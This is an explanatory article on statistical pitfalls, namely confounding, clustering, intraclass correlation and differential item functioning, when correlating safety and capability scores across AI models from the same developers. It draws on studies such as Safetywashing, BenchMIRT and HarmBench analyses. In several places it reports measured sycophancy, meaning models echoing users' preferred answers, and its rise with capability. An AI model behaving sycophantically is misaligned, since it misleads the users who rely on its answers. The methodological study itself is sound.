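# Developer and model-family effects in cross-model analyses of AI safety benchmarks

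## Why models from the same developer are not independent data points

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, which gives each model a safety score. The prompts might be requests for help with a crime, which a safe model should refuse, or questions that invite a popular misconception. To find out how safety scores relate to each other, or to a model's general ability, researchers usually run a few dozen language models through a set of benchmarks and put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then compute the correlation between two columns, treating each model as one data point. A value near 1 means that models with high scores in one column tend to have high scores in the other, a value near −1 means that they tend to have low scores in the other, and a value near 0 means that the two columns are only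 weakly related.

A pooled correlation is computed over all models, regardless of who made them. The standard formulas for its margin of error hold when the data points are independent, roughly as randomly sampled survey respondents are. Language models are not independent in this way, because a fairly small number of companies and institutes make most of them, usually several at a time and from the same materials.

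### What related models have in common

A model's developer is the organisation that trained and released it. A model family is a series of models that one developer trained with a common recipe and released together. Meta's Llama-2 family has models of three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Llama-3 is a separate family from the same developer.

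Models of different sizes within a family typically share a pretraining corpus, the very large body of text from which they first learn to predict words. That corpus strongly affects what a model learns about dangerous chemistry and which falsehoods it encounters most often. The developer then fine-tunes the models on example conversations and ratings of their answers, a stage known as post-training. This stage applies the developer's policy on which requests to refuse, usually with the same examples and ratings for every size. If customers can reach the models only through an online service, the developer also writes standing instructions that precede the user's message and may filter inputs and outputs.

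If a developer releases a model family in three sizes and its raters reward caution, all three models are likely to be cautious. Their high scores on a refusal benchmark then result from the same decision. Two families from one developer have less in common because training recipes change between generations, though data pipelines and policies often carry over.

A model's lineage, meaning the models it descends from, can cross company lines. A developer may fine-tune another organisation's released weights or train a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Stanford did both with Alpaca, fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA to follow instructions using text that an OpenAI model had written. Classifying Alpaca only under Stanford therefore leaves out its links to the Meta and OpenAI models, which matter most for its behaviour.

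### Safetywashing and its 26 chat models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made pooled correlations of this kind prominent in *Safetywashing*. They worried that a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety if the safety benchmark mostly tracked ability. To check for this, they needed a capability score, a single number summarising each model's results on general benchmarks.

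The capability score combines twelve tests, among them MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Each test's scores are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, which gives a matrix *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis finds the weighting of the columns, *PC*₁, along which the models differ most, and the capability score of model *i* is the *i*-th entry of *B*·*PC*₁. Tests that separate the models well get more weight than in a plain average. Among chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve tests.

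Finally, Ren and colleagues set the direction of each safety score so that higher meant safer, and computed its Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, with the capability score. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

They also ran base models and chat models separately. A base model has been through pretraining only, while a chat model has had post-training as well. There were 27 base models and 26 chat models, and some of the correlations were these:

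| Benchmark (higher = safer) | What it tests | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on social stereotypes | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.79 | −0.31 |
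| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.91 | −0.89 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general capability and training compute. These included tests of truthfulness, moral knowledge, and human preference for a model's answers. Jailbreak resistance did not show this correlation, and sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

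On HarmBench, more capable base models are much less resistant to jailbreaks, but this correlation is far weaker among chat models. Post-training evidently changes the correlation, which is a good reason to analyze base and chat models separately. But post-training recipes also differ between developers, and Ren and colleagues did not similarly adjust for developer.

The 26 chat models come from eight developers. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family accounts for eight models, including four of the six with the lowest capability scores, so the low end of the capability scale largely reflects one company's training choices. Meta supplies five models, and the other six developers supply one to three each. The pooled correlation mostly compares models from different developers, which make up 278 of the 325 possible pairs.

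In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ren and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They warn that derivatives of a single model, such as Llama-2, can skew the results, and they give this as a reason for using a diverse set of models. However, their sensitivity test drops one capability benchmark at a time, never a model or a developer.

A comparison of the two versions serves as a rough substitute for that missing test. The conference list has 22 chat models, without Mixtral 8x22B, Falcon 180B, DBRX and the smallest Qwen1.5. The strong correlations barely differ: TruthfulQA is at 0.83 there and ETHICS at 0.80. The BBQ figure for ambiguous questions is 0.29 in one version and −0.37 in the other. The capability tests also differ somewhat between versions, so the four models may not be the whole cause, but a weak correlation over two dozen related models is clearly not something to lean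 on. (The results for MACHIAVELLI, a test of power-seeking in text games, are about 0.5 in one version and about −0.5 in the other. Such a close mirror image looks more like a reversed scoring direction than an effect of the models.)

### BenchMIRT and the recent picture

The models in *Safetywashing* are now several generations old. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, covers a larger and somewhat newer set of 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. BenchMIRT allows each model to have several abilities.

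Ai2 did not specify in advance which benchmarks were supposed to measure what. Its analysis produced two dimensions, one associated with the reasoning benchmarks and the other with the safety benchmarks, and repeating the analysis from scratch produced the same two. Six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlate with the safety dimension at between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute size (the sign of such a dimension is arbitrary, and is negative in Ai2's table). Their correlations with general reasoning range from −0.16 to 0.40. BBQ correlates at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. WMDP correlates at −0.89 with reasoning, almost exactly the figure that Ren and colleagues found two years earlier.

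In both studies, refusal of harmful requests is largely separate from ability, while some benchmarks labeled as safety tests mostly measure ability. The direction of HarmBench's correlation differs, however. It is 0.32 with general reasoning in Ai2's sample, but between −0.43 and −0.18 with capability in the 2024 chat models, depending on the kind of attack. Developers may later have given their more capable models more refusal training, but this is only a guess, because the attacks and capability measures also differ between the studies.

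BenchMIRT also pools its models. Ai2's announcement gives no breakdown by developer and describes no adjustment for developer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses the same type of method to study compliance with harmful requests, excessive refusal and truthfulness. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cautions more generally that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. An exam board typically has thousands of unrelated candidates, whereas Ai2 had 100 models, some of which were presumably related.

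### Confounding and clustering

Relatedness among models causes two separate problems, and people often treat them as one. A simple equation helps to keep them apart. Write the safety score of model *i* from developer *d* as

*s*ᵢ = *a*_d + *b*·*c*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is the model's capability score, *b* is the change in safety that goes with one more unit of capability when the developer stays the same, *a*_d is a level common to all of that developer's models, and *e*ᵢ is whatever remains.

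Confounding arises when *a*_d and capability are correlated across developers. Suppose one developer has three models with capability scores of 1, 2 and 3, and each refuses 60% of harmful requests. A richer developer has three models with scores of 4, 5 and 6, and each refuses 90%. Within each company, capability makes no difference to refusal, so *b* is zero. Yet the Pearson correlation between capability and refusal over all six models is 0.88. This correlation accurately describes the pooled data but is wrong as an estimate of capability's effect on refusal. Adding more models from the same two companies would not bring it down to zero.

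*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called shash42 described a realistic case in which capability and safety would rise together even if neither affected the other. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers may have more safety research to apply. The commenter also noted that choosing more models with safety training could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation.

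Clustering makes the pooled correlation less precise, even if *a*_d is unrelated to capability. In that case, the correlation is right on average, but *a*_d repeats in every row from developer *d*, so an unusually strict company shifts all of its models in the same direction. These shared errors do not cancel out as independent errors do. For a true correlation of zero, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 1/√(*n*−1), or 0.20 for 26 independent models. If each of the eight developers' models were exact copies of one another, there would be only eight data points, and the standard error would be about 0.38.

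Real model families lie between these extremes because their members differ considerably in capability. The Qwen1.5 chat models alone range from −7.56 to 2.46 on Ren and colleagues' capability scale, where the best model scores 4.85. Clustering is likely to be worse when both of the scores being compared measure safety, because a single refusal policy can affect both.

Whether the models are independent could change which of Ai2's correlations are statistically significant. Ai2 puts an asterisk on correlations with *p* < 0.01, meaning that chance would produce a correlation at least that strong less than 1% of the time if there were no true relation. For 100 independent models the cut-off is about 0.26, consistent with Ai2's asterisks (0.27 has one and 0.21 does not). If the 100 models carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, an illustrative figure, the cut-off would rise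 to about 0.51. HarmBench's correlation of 0.32 with general reasoning would then lose its asterisk, as would the 0.40 for WildGuardTest, another test of harmful requests. The correlations of 0.84 and above between jailbreak tests and the safety dimension would keep theirs.

An analyst has to change the estimate itself to address confounding, for instance by comparing models only with others from the same developer. This splits the pooled correlation into a part within developers and a part between them. For clustering, the analyst can keep the estimate and compute its standard error by group. Adding ten more sizes of Qwen would do little for either problem. Models from ten new developers would improve precision, but the confounding would remain if richer companies generally both build more capable models and spend more on safety.

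### Two questions for one correlation

How much confounding matters depends on what the reader wants to learn from the correlation. A buyer who has seen a model's result on test A may want to know whether models on the market today that are safer on A also tend to be safer on B. Differences between developers are part of that answer, so there is no reason to remove them, and the pooled correlation is the right quantity if the sample resembles the market. Neither sample here resembles it very well. Ren and colleagues left closed models such as GPT-4o out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and Ai2's 100 models are all open-weight and date from March 2025 or earlier. Clustering also remains a concern, at least for a buyer whose next model may come from a developer outside the sample.

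A developer is more likely to want to know whether making a model more capable, or training it to refuse more on test A, will change its result on test B. Stable differences between developers get in the way of answering this, and a pooled correlation can be badly misleading, as the six-model example shows.

Ren and colleagues report correlations that describe existing models, but they also write that scores on many safety datasets can go up "simply by increasing the capabilities of the model", which is a claim about what changing a model would do. In reply to shash42, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show a causal connection and that they depend on the set of models. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and added that the method makes most sense within one class of models, such as chat models, or even within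 one family.

The remark carries some weight because the commenter, adamk, appears to be Adam Khoja, the third author of *Safetywashing*. The adamk account is the first-listed author of the forum post, and an audio edition names Khoja as that post's publisher. Still, this is one author's comment in a discussion thread, and *Safetywashing* itself separates models only by class. Its data would hardly have allowed a further split by family, because only the Qwen1.5 family has more than three members among the chat models.

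## How much of the variation in safety scores lies between developers

Confounding and clustering both depend on how much the common level *a*_d differs between developers. If *a*_d were nearly the same for every developer, ignoring the grouping would make very little difference to an analysis. The most useful figures come from a study of 18 models, though calculating the share of variation between developers from them takes some work. Larger data sets give much smaller shares, but much of the difference arises because the shares are fractions of different totals.

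### Variance components and the intraclass correlation

Leave capability aside for the moment, and write the safety score of model *i* from developer *d* as

*s*ᵢ = *μ* + *a*_d + *e*ᵢ

where *μ* is the average over all developers. The between-developer variance, *τ*², is the variance of *a*_d from one developer to another. The within-developer variance, *σ*², is the variance of *e*ᵢ among models from the same developer. Statisticians call these variance components, because they add up to the total variance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total that lies between developers:

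ICC = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

It is also the correlation to expect between the scores of two models picked at random from the same developer. At an ICC of 0, two models from one company resemble each other no more than two models from different companies do. In the six-model example above, where each company's three models had identical refusal rates, the ICC is 1. (The same number determines how much precision an analysis loses to clustering.)

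An analyst can also compute an ICC with model families as the groups. This family ICC is normally larger than the developer ICC, because differences between families include both the differences between developers and the differences between generations of one developer's models.

Estimating *τ*² as the variance of the developers' average scores gives too large a figure. An average over *k* models depends partly on which models are in the sample, so the averages have a variance of *τ*² + *σ*²/*k*. Suppose that developers do not differ at all, that *σ*² is 1, and that each developer has three models. The averages will still have a variance of about 0.33. An analyst who used that as *τ*² would report that 25% of the variation lies between developers, when the true share is zero.

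The corrected estimate of *τ*², the variance between developers, is *B* − *W*/*k*, where *B* is the observed variance of the developer averages, *W* is the average variance within developers, and *k* is the number of models per developer. The estimate is sometimes negative, and analysts then usually report zero. With only one model per developer, *W* cannot be calculated, so analysts cannot separate the developer's effect from the peculiarities of that model.

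### Eighteen models on eighteen behaviours

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Each test item is a short passage with four blanks, which the model fills from lists of options. The options for one blank span a behavioural scale and are scored from 1 to 5. The other three blanks are decoys meant to make the item's purpose harder to recognise, though Bosnjakovic found no evidence that they shifted the scores.

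Each of the 18 behavioural dimensions has 118 to 258 items. Fourteen are deficiency dimensions, where one end of the scale is a definite failure, such as deferring to a user who claims authority or presenting two sides as equal when the evidence favours one. A lower score is safer on all but one of these, which has a reversed scale. The other four, which Bosnjakovic calls valence dimensions, measure leanings (toward existing institutions, for example) and have no correct end.

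Bosnjakovic counted a difference between two developers as meaningful if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 0.2 standard deviations of the individual answers. Of 230 possible pairs, 79 met both conditions. Sycophancy accounted for the most. On Moral Sycophancy, for example, Meta's models averaged 2.03 and Anthropic's 1.48. Developers barely differed on some dimensions, such as Conflict De-escalation (keeping the peace at the cost of truth), where their averages all fell between 2.22 and 2.29.

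The significance tests pool several hundred answers per developer, but these come from only three or four models. Bosnjakovic acknowledges that this makes the *p*-values too low, and relies mainly on the size of the differences.

#### A consistent ranking

Bosnjakovic's main result concerns rank order. Five developers took part in every test run (xAI did not). Ranked from 1 for the least deficient to 5 for the most, they had these average ranks over the 14 deficiency dimensions:

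| Developer | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.64 |
| OpenAI | 2.29 |
| Mistral | 2.79 |
| Google | 3.79 |
| Meta | 4.50 |

Kendall's *W* measures how closely the 14 rankings agree. If they were all identical, the average ranks would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their squared distances from the midpoint of 3 would add up to 10. The actual squared distances add up to 5.27, so *W* is 0.527. Agreement this strong would be very unlikely if the developers' ranks on each dimension were random (*p* = 6 × 10⁻⁶).

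Only three of the four valence dimensions included all five developers, and for those three *W* was 0.289 (*p* = 0.48). Bosnjakovic concludes that developers differ consistently in how well their models avoid recognised failures, but not in ideological lean.

The evidence for the claim about lean is thin. *W* depends on the number of rankings, and purely random ones give an average of 0.33 when there are three but only 0.07 when there are 14. Converting *W* into the average rank correlation between pairs of dimensions corrects for this, and gives 0.49 for the deficiency dimensions and −0.07 for the valence dimensions. This looks like a real contrast, but there are only three valence rankings. Even if they had agreed with each other as well as the deficiency rankings do, *W* would have been about 0.66, below the roughly 0.79 needed for significance at the 5% level.

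The deficiency result's 14 dimensions include five kinds of sycophancy and two versions of False Balance, one with the scale reversed, so they amount to fewer than 14 separate pieces of evidence. More importantly, a consistent ranking of developers does not require a developer effect. If some models are better than others at everything, and the 18 models are split into six groups at random, the group with the worst model will tend to rank near the bottom on many dimensions, and *W* will be well above its chance level. A fair check, which Bosnjakovic does not report, would be to shuffle the models among the developers many times and see how often *W* reaches 0.527.

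#### One small Llama model

Meta had the worst average of the five developers on False Balance (1.67, where lower is better) because of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 2.23. Meta's other two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, scored 1.34 and 1.44. The 70B model did better than every Anthropic model (1.40 to 1.45).

Bosnjakovic recalculated the rankings without the 8B model. Meta then came third on False Balance and Emotional Sycophancy, where it had been last, and fourth on Authority-Weighted Sycophancy. It stayed last on Moral Sycophancy, Emotional Calibration and Consciousness Defensiveness. (On False Balance the printed scores would actually put Meta second, since its two larger models average 1.39 and Anthropic's three average 1.42.)

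Bosnjakovic keeps the 8B model in the main results, arguing that a company standardising on open-weight models would use such a model for its cheaper traffic. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know what a supplier's range is like, but less so for someone estimating the effect of Meta's training policy, because the average then mixes policy with model size. The other line-ups are not matched for capability either. Anthropic's includes a flagship model, while Google's consists mostly of the cheaper Flash models.

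This mismatch seems more serious than Bosnjakovic suggests, because a small model that does badly across the board would make its developer rank consistently low. Bosnjakovic treats the mismatch as a limit on how far the results generalise, not as a confound for the consistent ranking.

#### From the published ratio to an ICC

For each dimension, Bosnjakovic divided the standard deviation of the developers' averages by the average standard deviation of models within a developer. This ratio ranges from 0.84 on False Balance to 2.09 on Moral Sycophancy. The paper does not report an ICC.

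A rough conversion is possible. The square of the ratio is approximately *B*/*W*. With three models per developer, subtracting 1/3 gives an estimate of *τ*²/*σ*², which can be called *q*, and the ICC is *q*/(1 + *q*). These figures are a back-of-the-envelope calculation and not a result that Bosnjakovic claims:

| Dimension | Ratio | Ratio squared | *q* | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Balance (lowest) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
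| Moral Sycophancy (highest) | 2.09 | 4.37 | 4.03 | 0.80 |

Without the subtraction, the ICCs would have been 0.41 and 0.81, so the correction greatly changes the lower ICC but barely affects the higher one.

The figures range from 0.27 to 0.80 across dimensions, and each one also has a very wide margin of error. For six groups of three, the standard 95% interval goes from 0 to about 0.81 for False Balance and from about 0.44 to 0.97 for Moral Sycophancy.

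Both figures are probably also too high. *W* should be the average of the within-developer variances, but the published ratio uses the square of the average standard deviation, which is smaller when some developers' models vary much more than others', as they do here. On False Balance, the standard deviation is about 0.03 for Anthropic's models and 0.49 for Meta's. Squaring the average of these two gives 0.07, whereas the average of the two variances is 0.12. If a similar discrepancy held across all six developers, the ICC would drop to about 0.05 for False Balance and about 0.68 for Moral Sycophancy.

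Developers very likely differ on Moral Sycophancy, where Meta still ranks last when its 8B model is excluded. On False Balance, the data are compatible with almost no developer effect. Bosnjakovic interprets the variation between developers as similar in size to the variation between a developer's models. This is a fair summary, but the relative sizes vary considerably by dimension.

#### Newer generations score lower

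Some of the variation within a developer has to do with time. Bosnjakovic compared successive major versions from four developers on the deficiency dimensions with complete data, and found that the newer model scored lower (safer) in 26 of 30 comparisons:

| Developer | Older and newer model | Newer model lower |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
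| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini, Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

Smaller updates showed no such pattern. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, for example, the newer model scored lower on 4 of 8 dimensions.

Bosnjakovic gives a *p*-value of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 26 of the 30 comparisons going the same way, but this treats the comparisons as independent when they come from only four pairs of models. All four pairs would lean the same way by chance one time in eight. The pattern is suggestive, and it fits the idea that developers have been putting more work into post-training, which Bosnjakovic proposes but does not test. It differs from the older finding, in Ren and colleagues' data among others, that more capable models are more sycophantic.

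For the ICC, a trend of this kind can work in either direction. If every developer's line-up covers the same years, the trend adds to the variance within developers and makes the ICC smaller. If one developer's line-up is older than the rest, the trend makes that developer look worse, and part of what appears to be a developer effect is really a matter of age. (Developers also change their recipes at different times, which no single *a*_d can represent.)

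### The same gap as a share of different totals

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a far smaller share. Six models, each from a different developer, answered questions from four safety benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks that models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, software that calls the model several times, for instance to split up a task or criticise a draft. This produced 60,112 answers, each scored as safe or unsafe.

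Gringras then divided the variance of these outcomes by source. The choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. Another 1.9% comes from some models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another (the interaction of model and benchmark). Most of the rest, 77.6% of the total, is residual variation among answers from the same model on the same benchmark with the same scaffold.

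(Different figures are still in circulation. The web page for *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives 19.3% for the benchmark and 8.1% for the model, from 62,808 answers, and Gringras's forum post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* also has the 19.3%. The current version of the paper replaces both. Among other changes, it leaves out 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and not from the intended Gemini 3 Pro.)

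Although the model share is only 1.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 80.5% of the time overall and DeepSeek V3.2 only 66.8%. The share is small because it is a fraction of the variance of single answers, each of which is scored 0 or 1. If two models answer equally many questions and have safe rates of 70% and 80%, the variance of all their answers together is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between the two models is 0.05² = 0.0025, so a gap of ten percentage points, which most buyers would care about, accounts for only 1.3% of the total.

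Bosnjakovic's data show the same thing. On Moral Sycophancy, Meta and Anthropic differ by 0.591 standard deviations of the individual answers. For two groups of equal size, this means the developer accounts for about 8% of the variance in those answers. This is compatible with the ICC of 0.80 for the same dimension, because the ICC refers to the models' average scores, where most of the item-to-item variation has cancelled out.

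Cross-model correlations use one score per model, so the relevant share is the ICC of those scores, and a figure like 1.5% does not show that the grouping is harmless. We cannot estimate that ICC from Gringras's data because they include only one model per developer. The difference between Opus and DeepSeek could reflect how the two companies develop their models or just the particular models tested.

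#### Do model differences carry over between benchmarks?

Gringras also analysed safe rates instead of single answers, for the five models with complete data, to estimate how well a model's average over the four benchmarks and four set-ups would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient, *G*, measures this as the share of variance in the averages that reflects lasting differences between models. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

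The interval is too wide to conclude much from. The estimate is low mainly because models differ in which benchmarks they do well on. The interaction of model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance in the safe rates, while stable differences between models had a standard deviation of only about 2.6 percentage points.

This result can be reconciled with Bosnjakovic's consistent ranking. Bosnjakovic's dimensions share a format and often a theme, whereas Gringras's benchmarks include tests of needless refusal, bias, truthfulness and sycophancy. A developer could easily do well on one of these and badly on another. It is therefore safer to estimate a separate ICC for each benchmark than to assume that each developer has a general level of safety that applies across benchmarks.

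#### Leaderboard contributors

A much larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers capability rather than safety. It analyses more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the company Hugging Face. Each observation is one model's score on one of six benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro or a set of difficult mathematics problems. The study fits a statistical model with random effects for the benchmark, the architecture, the contributor and the type of deployment (for example, whether a model has had chat training), and for their interactions.

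The benchmark accounts for 43.1% of the variance, the contributor for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2% and the deployment type for 1.9%. The interactions and the residual account for the rest.

Hardy and colleagues grouped models into contributors by the Hugging Face account that submitted them, combined with information on whether the model and its base model were still available. These contributors are not developers in the usual sense, since a hobbyist who fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result is a separate contributor from Meta. The architecture category records the base architecture and its generation, so some of what Meta contributed to the hobbyist's model is counted under architecture instead. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the contributor share as the causal effect of a person or organisation.

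The 8.6% contributor share also depends on the denominator. Benchmarks account for 43.1% of the variation, mostly because some are harder than others, which makes no difference when comparing models on a single benchmark. Excluding that 43.1% from the total raises the contributor share to about 15% and the architecture share to about 7%.

The shares also depend on the statistical model. When Hardy and colleagues dropped the interactions, the contributor share of the full variance rose from 8.6% to 13.8%, and the architecture share from 4.2% to 10.1%. With the coarsest grouping, which sorted contributors by account alone and architectures by broad model family, the shares were 13.8% and 9.2%. The contributor share was larger than the architecture share under every grouping, so the order seems fairly robust even though the percentages are not.

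| Study | Share | Of what | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnjakovic (rough conversion) | 27% to 80%, probably too high | Variance of models' average scores on one behavioural dimension | Developer |
| Gringras | 1.5% | Variance of single safe or unsafe answers across four safety benchmarks | Model, with one per developer |
| Hardy and colleagues | 8.6% | Variance of models' scores across six capability benchmarks | Hugging Face account and availability |

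Only the top row comes close to showing how much of the variation in safety scores lies between developers, and it is based on just 18 models. It also doesn't cover refusal benchmarks like HarmBench, where company policy probably matters most.

### Developer differences on single questions

Two developers' models can have the same average score and still behave differently. One company's models might refuse nearly all requests about weapons but reproduce song lyrics when asked, while another's do the reverse. An ICC for the total score would not show this difference.

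Educational testing has a method for finding such differences, which are called differential item functioning (DIF). A math problem shows DIF if girls and boys with equal mathematical ability solve it at different rates, perhaps because it requires some knowledge of baseball. A difference in average ability between the groups does not count as DIF.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI developers in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used published results from HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks from Stanford University, to test whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the scores. Three of the four relevant data sets were of no use for this because models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, which left hardly any variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still distinguished between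 the models.

The data consist of 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items. Two language models had judged each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both judges gave it the best possible rating. The analysis then went as follows:

1. They fitted an item response model, the type of model that Ai2 also used, which gives every AI model a refusal ability *θ* and every item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a* (how sharply the item separates strong from weak models). The probability of a pass is *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *σ* here stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.
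2. They chose developers with at least eight models. Only OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11, had enough.
3. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability. For each item, they compared the pass rates of OpenAI and Anthropic models within each band and combined the three comparisons into one number, the Mantel-Haenszel statistic.
4. To find out how large this statistic gets by chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results from the fitted model, in which developers made no difference. They recorded the largest statistic in each simulated set and used the 95th percentile of these as the cut-off. If the simulation is realistic, there is only a 5% chance of flagging any item wrongly.
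5. They repeated the comparison with a logistic regression that uses the exact ability estimate instead of three bands.

This procedure flagged 13 items, or 17 with the logistic regression, when it used a single measure of refusal ability for the whole benchmark. On these items, OpenAI and Anthropic models of apparently equal refusal ability passed at different rates.

Stewart and colleagues then gave each model a separate ability for each of HarmBench's three categories: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They matched models on the relevant ability only, so for a copyright item they compared models with similar results on copyright. The number of flags fell from 13 to 1, and from 17 to 2 with the logistic regression. A finer division into seven types of harm gave 2 and 5 flags, mostly for cybercrime.

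#### Why the flags disappear

Matching on a single score probably paired models that were not comparable. A model that is strict about copyright and lax about direct requests may have the same overall score as a model with the opposite pattern, but the two will differ on many items. If the models that are strict about copyright mostly come from one developer, these differences will look like DIF by developer.

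There is good evidence that HarmBench combines different abilities. The estimated abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but the copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful. The version with three abilities also predicted held-out results better than the best single-ability version in all five random splits of the data.

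OpenAI and Anthropic models could still differ substantially on copyright, even though matching them on copyright ability reduces the number of flagged items. The copyright ability comes from the same 100 copyright items that the procedure then tests for DIF. If one developer's models are better at refusing all of them, those models get a higher copyright ability, and the matching removes the difference before the test begins. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the drop in flags is consistent with an effect of lumping items together but does not rule out real developer differences within a type of harm. A developer difference that is uniform across a category would appear in the ICC for that category's score, which they did not calculate.

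In another of their comparisons, closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, scored 0.776 on average, and open-weight models scored 0.507. Despite this large gap, no item showed differential item functioning (DIF) between the two groups under any of the scoring schemes.

The single-score count of 13 may itself be too high. Stewart and colleagues point out that models from one developer share training pipelines, so they are not independent test takers, and this could inflate the apparent DIF. The simulations in step 4 leave out this dependence because they generate each model's answers independently, given its ability. If a quirk of training makes a whole series of Claude models fail the same item, for example, real data will produce large statistics more often than the simulations do, and the cut-off will be too low. With 11 Anthropic models spread over three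 bands of ability, a few related failures could be enough to flag an item.

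## Correlations within and between developers, and what fixed effects do

A pooled correlation between capability and safety reflects both whether developers with more capable models tend to have safer ones and whether a developer's more capable models are safer than its less capable ones. These between-developer and within-developer relationships can have opposite signs, and simple algebra gives the weight of each in the pooled correlation.

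### Splitting the pooled correlation

Let *x* be a model's capability score and *y* its safety score, with higher meaning safer. The groups here are developers, but the algebra is the same for families. For model *i* from developer *d*, the distance from the overall average has two parts:

*x*ᵢ − *x̄* = (*x̄*_d − *x̄*) + (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*_d)

The first part is how far the developer's average is from the overall average, and the second is how far the model is from its own developer's average. The same holds for *y*. Multiplying the expression for *x* by the one for *y* and adding up over all models gives four sums. Two of them multiply a developer's average by deviations from that average, and these are zero because the deviations cancel out within each developer. What remains is

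*T*_xy = *A*_xy + *D*_xy

where *T*_xy is the total sum of products, *A*_xy is the part that comes from developer averages, and *D*_xy is the part that comes from deviations within developers. Writing *x* twice gives the corresponding sums of squares, *T*_xx = *A*_xx + *D*_xx, and likewise for *y*.

A correlation is a sum of products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares. The pooled correlation uses the *T* sums, the between-group correlation *r*_between uses the *A* sums, and the within-group correlation *r*_within uses the *D* sums. Let *e*_x² = *A*_xx/*T*_xx be the between-group share of the sum of squares for capability, and *e*_y² the same for safety. Substituting these gives

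*r*_pooled = *e*_x *e*_y *r*_between + √(1 − *e*_x²) √(1 − *e*_y²) *r*_within

- *r*_between is the correlation of the developers' average scores. Each developer counts once for every model it has in the sample, so a company with eight models has eight times the weight of a company with one.
- *e*_x *e*_y is the weight on that correlation. It is large only if developers differ a lot on both capability and safety.
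- *r*_within is the correlation of the models' deviations from their own developer's average.
- The two square roots give the weight on *r*_within, which is large only if models from the same developer differ a lot on both scores.

The formula is exact for any data set, however the scores arose. It also holds for Spearman correlations if the analyst first replaces every score with its rank among all the models.

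The share *e*² resembles the intraclass correlation, but the formula needs it without the correction for chance.

The two weights add up to 1 when *e*_x and *e*_y are equal, and to less than 1 otherwise, so a pooled correlation can be weaker than both the within-developer and between-developer correlations.

### Two invented data sets

Suppose that developers A, B and C have three models each, and that safety is the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses. The capability scores are the same in both data sets.

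| Developer | Capability | Safety, first data set | Safety, second data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 42, 40, 38 | 54, 63, 72 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 62, 60, 58 | 51, 60, 69 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 82, 80, 78 | 48, 57, 66 |

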